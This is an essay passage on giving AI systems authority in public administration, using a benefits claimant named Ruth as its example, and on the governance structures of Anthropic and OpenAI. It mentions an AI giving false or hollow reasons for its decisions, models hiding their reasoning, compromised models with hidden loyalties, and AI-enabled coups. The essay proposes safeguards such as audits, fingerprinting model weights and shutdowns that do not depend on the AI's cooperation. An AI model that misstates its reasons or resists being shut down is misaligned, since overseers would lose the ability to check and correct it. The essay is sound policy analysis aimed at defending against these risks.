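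Another special share, with no expiry date, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. According to the filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they would influence a product like Ruth's judge only through the directors they chose. Employees hold another class of shares that votes on certain protections. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Shortly before the listing, a pseudonymous forum writer noted that the trustees elect their own successors and that the trust agreement was not public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

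OpenAI says that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its business. The foundation kept control under an agreement that the company reached in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by critics of the company, only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety and security committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) says that the committee is supposed to be able to halt a model's release, and that directors may not consider shareholders' profits in such decisions.

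Separate directors would not remove every conflict, because the money the foundation can give away also depends on the company's success. The foundation held shares and rights in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The agreement could also change. One observer told Fortune (2026) that they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it so the company could sell shares at a better price.

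A formal power of dismissal can have little effect in practice. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the authority to dismiss him but could not run the company against the wishes of its staff and investors. A benefits department that couldn't pay anyone without its supplier would have similar trouble dismissing that supplier.

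Altman has since argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Both companies' structures may restrain investors who want quicker profits, but Ruth cannot vote for a trustee or a director. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, who dealt with OpenAI, come closest to giving the public a say, but they answer only to their own states' voters. A government should therefore treat these arrangements as an extra safeguard and put its own protections in the contract, including the right to keep running the system or replace it without the company's help.

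### What the companies tell their models about power

Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids the model to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Like the coup argument, it says that seizing power has always needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier or official might. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly. OpenAI's late 2025 Model Spec states that nobody should use the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

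These are statements of the companies' intentions, and each company can rewrite its own. They may not cover every model. Anthropic's document applies to the general-purpose versions of Claude, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government that wanted an AI judge would probably want a specialised model.

Misuse of a benefits system may look like ordinary work. A model might refuse to list claimants who had attended a demonstration, but it would have less reason to refuse a request to check claims more strictly in twelve districts, even if all twelve voted for the opposition. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that some patterns of misuse become visible only across many sessions, and recommends that someone review the logs as well as relying on the model to refuse. It also recommends that governments adopt rules of their own, including one that their AI must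 not serve partisan interests, but acknowledges that such rules are hard to write. For example, "Follow the law" gives little guidance when a president and a court disagree about what the law is.

### What administrative law can teach

Legislatures have long given power to expert agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Nicholas Caputo examines how American law keeps such agencies in check and what might transfer to AI. An agency knows more about its field than the legislators who created it, and its aims can drift away from theirs, perhaps because an industry has captured it. Both problems would arise with an AI.

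Under American law, Congress can delegate power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must delegate explicitly on questions of major importance. "Pay each claimant what the statute provides" might serve as a principle for Ruth's system. "Reduce fraud" would be a poor one because it sets no limit on how many honest people the system may inconvenience.

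Courts can supervise an agency without being experts in its subject. They check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, and they reject justifications it made up later. Agencies also have to let the public comment on proposed rules, which is fairer and brings in knowledge that officials lack. Claimants might point out, for instance, that a travel database omits people who leave by ferry on foot. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them. By the same logic, an AI shouldn't have the final say on the limits of its own powers.

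Some of these checks would be weaker against an AI. Having to give reasons restrains an agency partly because it takes work, and partly because an employee may reveal that the official reasons are false. An AI could write a courteous reply to each of 50,000 comments in an afternoon, even if none of them had affected its decision. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's reasoning will eventually provide a better guarantee than we get from human agencies. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models reveal less of their reasoning in writing, which is discouraging. For now, the sounder part of Caputo's proposal is for AI to do much of the research and drafting while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result.

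### Six safeguards

Records tend to acquire new uses, and a narrow mandate addresses this. The system might be allowed to decide only whether people qualify for one benefit. The mandate has to restrict which records the software can open, because telling it to ignore Ruth's messages is a weaker safeguard than denying it access to them. The boundaries between tasks can still be unclear. Finding out where Ruth lives may reveal whom she lives with, which affects a different benefit, and an office could make a sensible argument for each small extension. Parliament could also widen the mandate whenever it liked, even with the independent reviewers that Rost suggests.

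If one body kept the record and another made the judgements, the judge wouldn't know everything. The judging system would ask a narrow question, such as whether Ruth had re-entered Britain by September, and an independent keeper would return the answer with the evidence. The office couldn't browse her messages, and the keeper would have no power to stop her money. But an office that could ask every day where Ruth was would have a record of her movements for the year by December, so the keeper has to count questions as well as approve them. The keeper would also become a tempting target for spies and ministers, which is a reason to leave the data with the separate bodies that already hold it.

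An expiry date guards against a temporary power becoming permanent through neglect. Roman dictators had a limit of six months. In the traditional story, which Rost retells, Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the emergency. Four centuries later Julius Caesar became dictator for life. In Britain, the law that governs the armed forces lapses unless Parliament renews it. But renewal can easily become a formality, especially if the office has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand. Before each vote, Parliament would need an estimate of what it would take to manage without the system.

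An appeal to a human tribunal can correct a mistake in one person's case, but only if she appeals and the tribunal has time to investigate. The tribunal's independence matters more than its kindness for controlling the system as a whole, so the office shouldn't appoint the tribunal's members, supply its software or be able to search the members' data. The tribunal can also do little about a rule that is lawful but cruel, because only the legislature can change it.

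Using independent models protects against a flaw or hidden loyalty in any one of them. Different suppliers may all have built on the same company's model, so buying from several isn't enough. *AI-Enabled Coups* raises this problem for weapons, where one AI developer could compromise the products of every manufacturer that used its systems. The paper also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model when training ends and storing it in several places, so that anyone can later check whether somebody has altered the model. A tribunal could use the fingerprint to confirm which version had decided Ruth's claim, but not whether that version had been trustworthy to begin with.

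The last safeguard is a shutdown that people have tested. Davidson and colleagues want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. A court or benefits office needs one too, but running without the system afterwards is the harder problem. If switching it off stopped everyone's payments, no minister would dare to do it. Payments should therefore continue at the last confirmed rate, and the office should practise by running one district without the system for a week each year. A shutdown still can't recover copies of the record that somebody has already taken.

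These protections depend on different people controlling them. A prime minister who appointed the record keeper, the tribunal and the person who can shut the system down would have largely defeated all six.

### What refusing would leave in place

People would still be subject to arbitrary power if AI had no authority. Human ministers continued Robodebt, and prosecutors pursued the subpostmasters. In many countries, judges may take bribes or instructions from the president's office. A tenant whose landlord is the judge's cousin would be freer under a machine that applied the law equally to tenant and landlord. The republican objection to domination also applies to such a judge.

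Caputo also suggests that governments have always had to choose between giving experts enough freedom to be useful and keeping them under control, and that better insight into an AI's reasoning might let them have more of both.

The countries with the most abusive officials are also those where the ruler would be most likely to control the AI. The ruler could exempt himself and his friends, and would no longer need human clerks, some of whom take bribes but some of whom protect dissidents by ignoring what they do. The case for AI authority is therefore easier to make in countries with independent courts, where people have less need of protection from officials.

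A partial answer is to start with powers that restrain officials. Canada's visa software can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse it. A benefits system could similarly release a payment when the office missed its deadline, or alert a court if officials treated opposition districts more harshly. If such a system made a mistake, the public would usually lose some money, which is easier to bear than Ruth losing her home. A government could still corrupt the system to favour its own supporters, so the system would need an audit too.

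### From a benefits office to advanced AI

Some of these points apply to authority over advanced AI in general. Whoever has the power to remove a system must be able to manage without it, whether the system pays benefits or guards a border. Dividing the work also helps. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that different human teams control different stages of a model's development, for much the same reason that a record keeper shouldn't also be a judge.

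A narrow mandate is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI, which is valuable because it can do almost anything, whereas a benefits system has one task and needs only certain data. The benefits office also works under a parliament, courts and police that are stronger than it is, but the developer of the most capable AI might have better advice and better hackers than the government supervising it. Errors could also be harder to reverse. The office can repay Ruth with interest, but a country might have no way to undo a successful coup.

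Sharing an advanced AI's abilities among many organisations makes it harder for any one of them to overpower the rest. But sharing the record in the same way would let many more people read Ruth's messages, so the organisations that check one another's AI should not each have a copy of the record.
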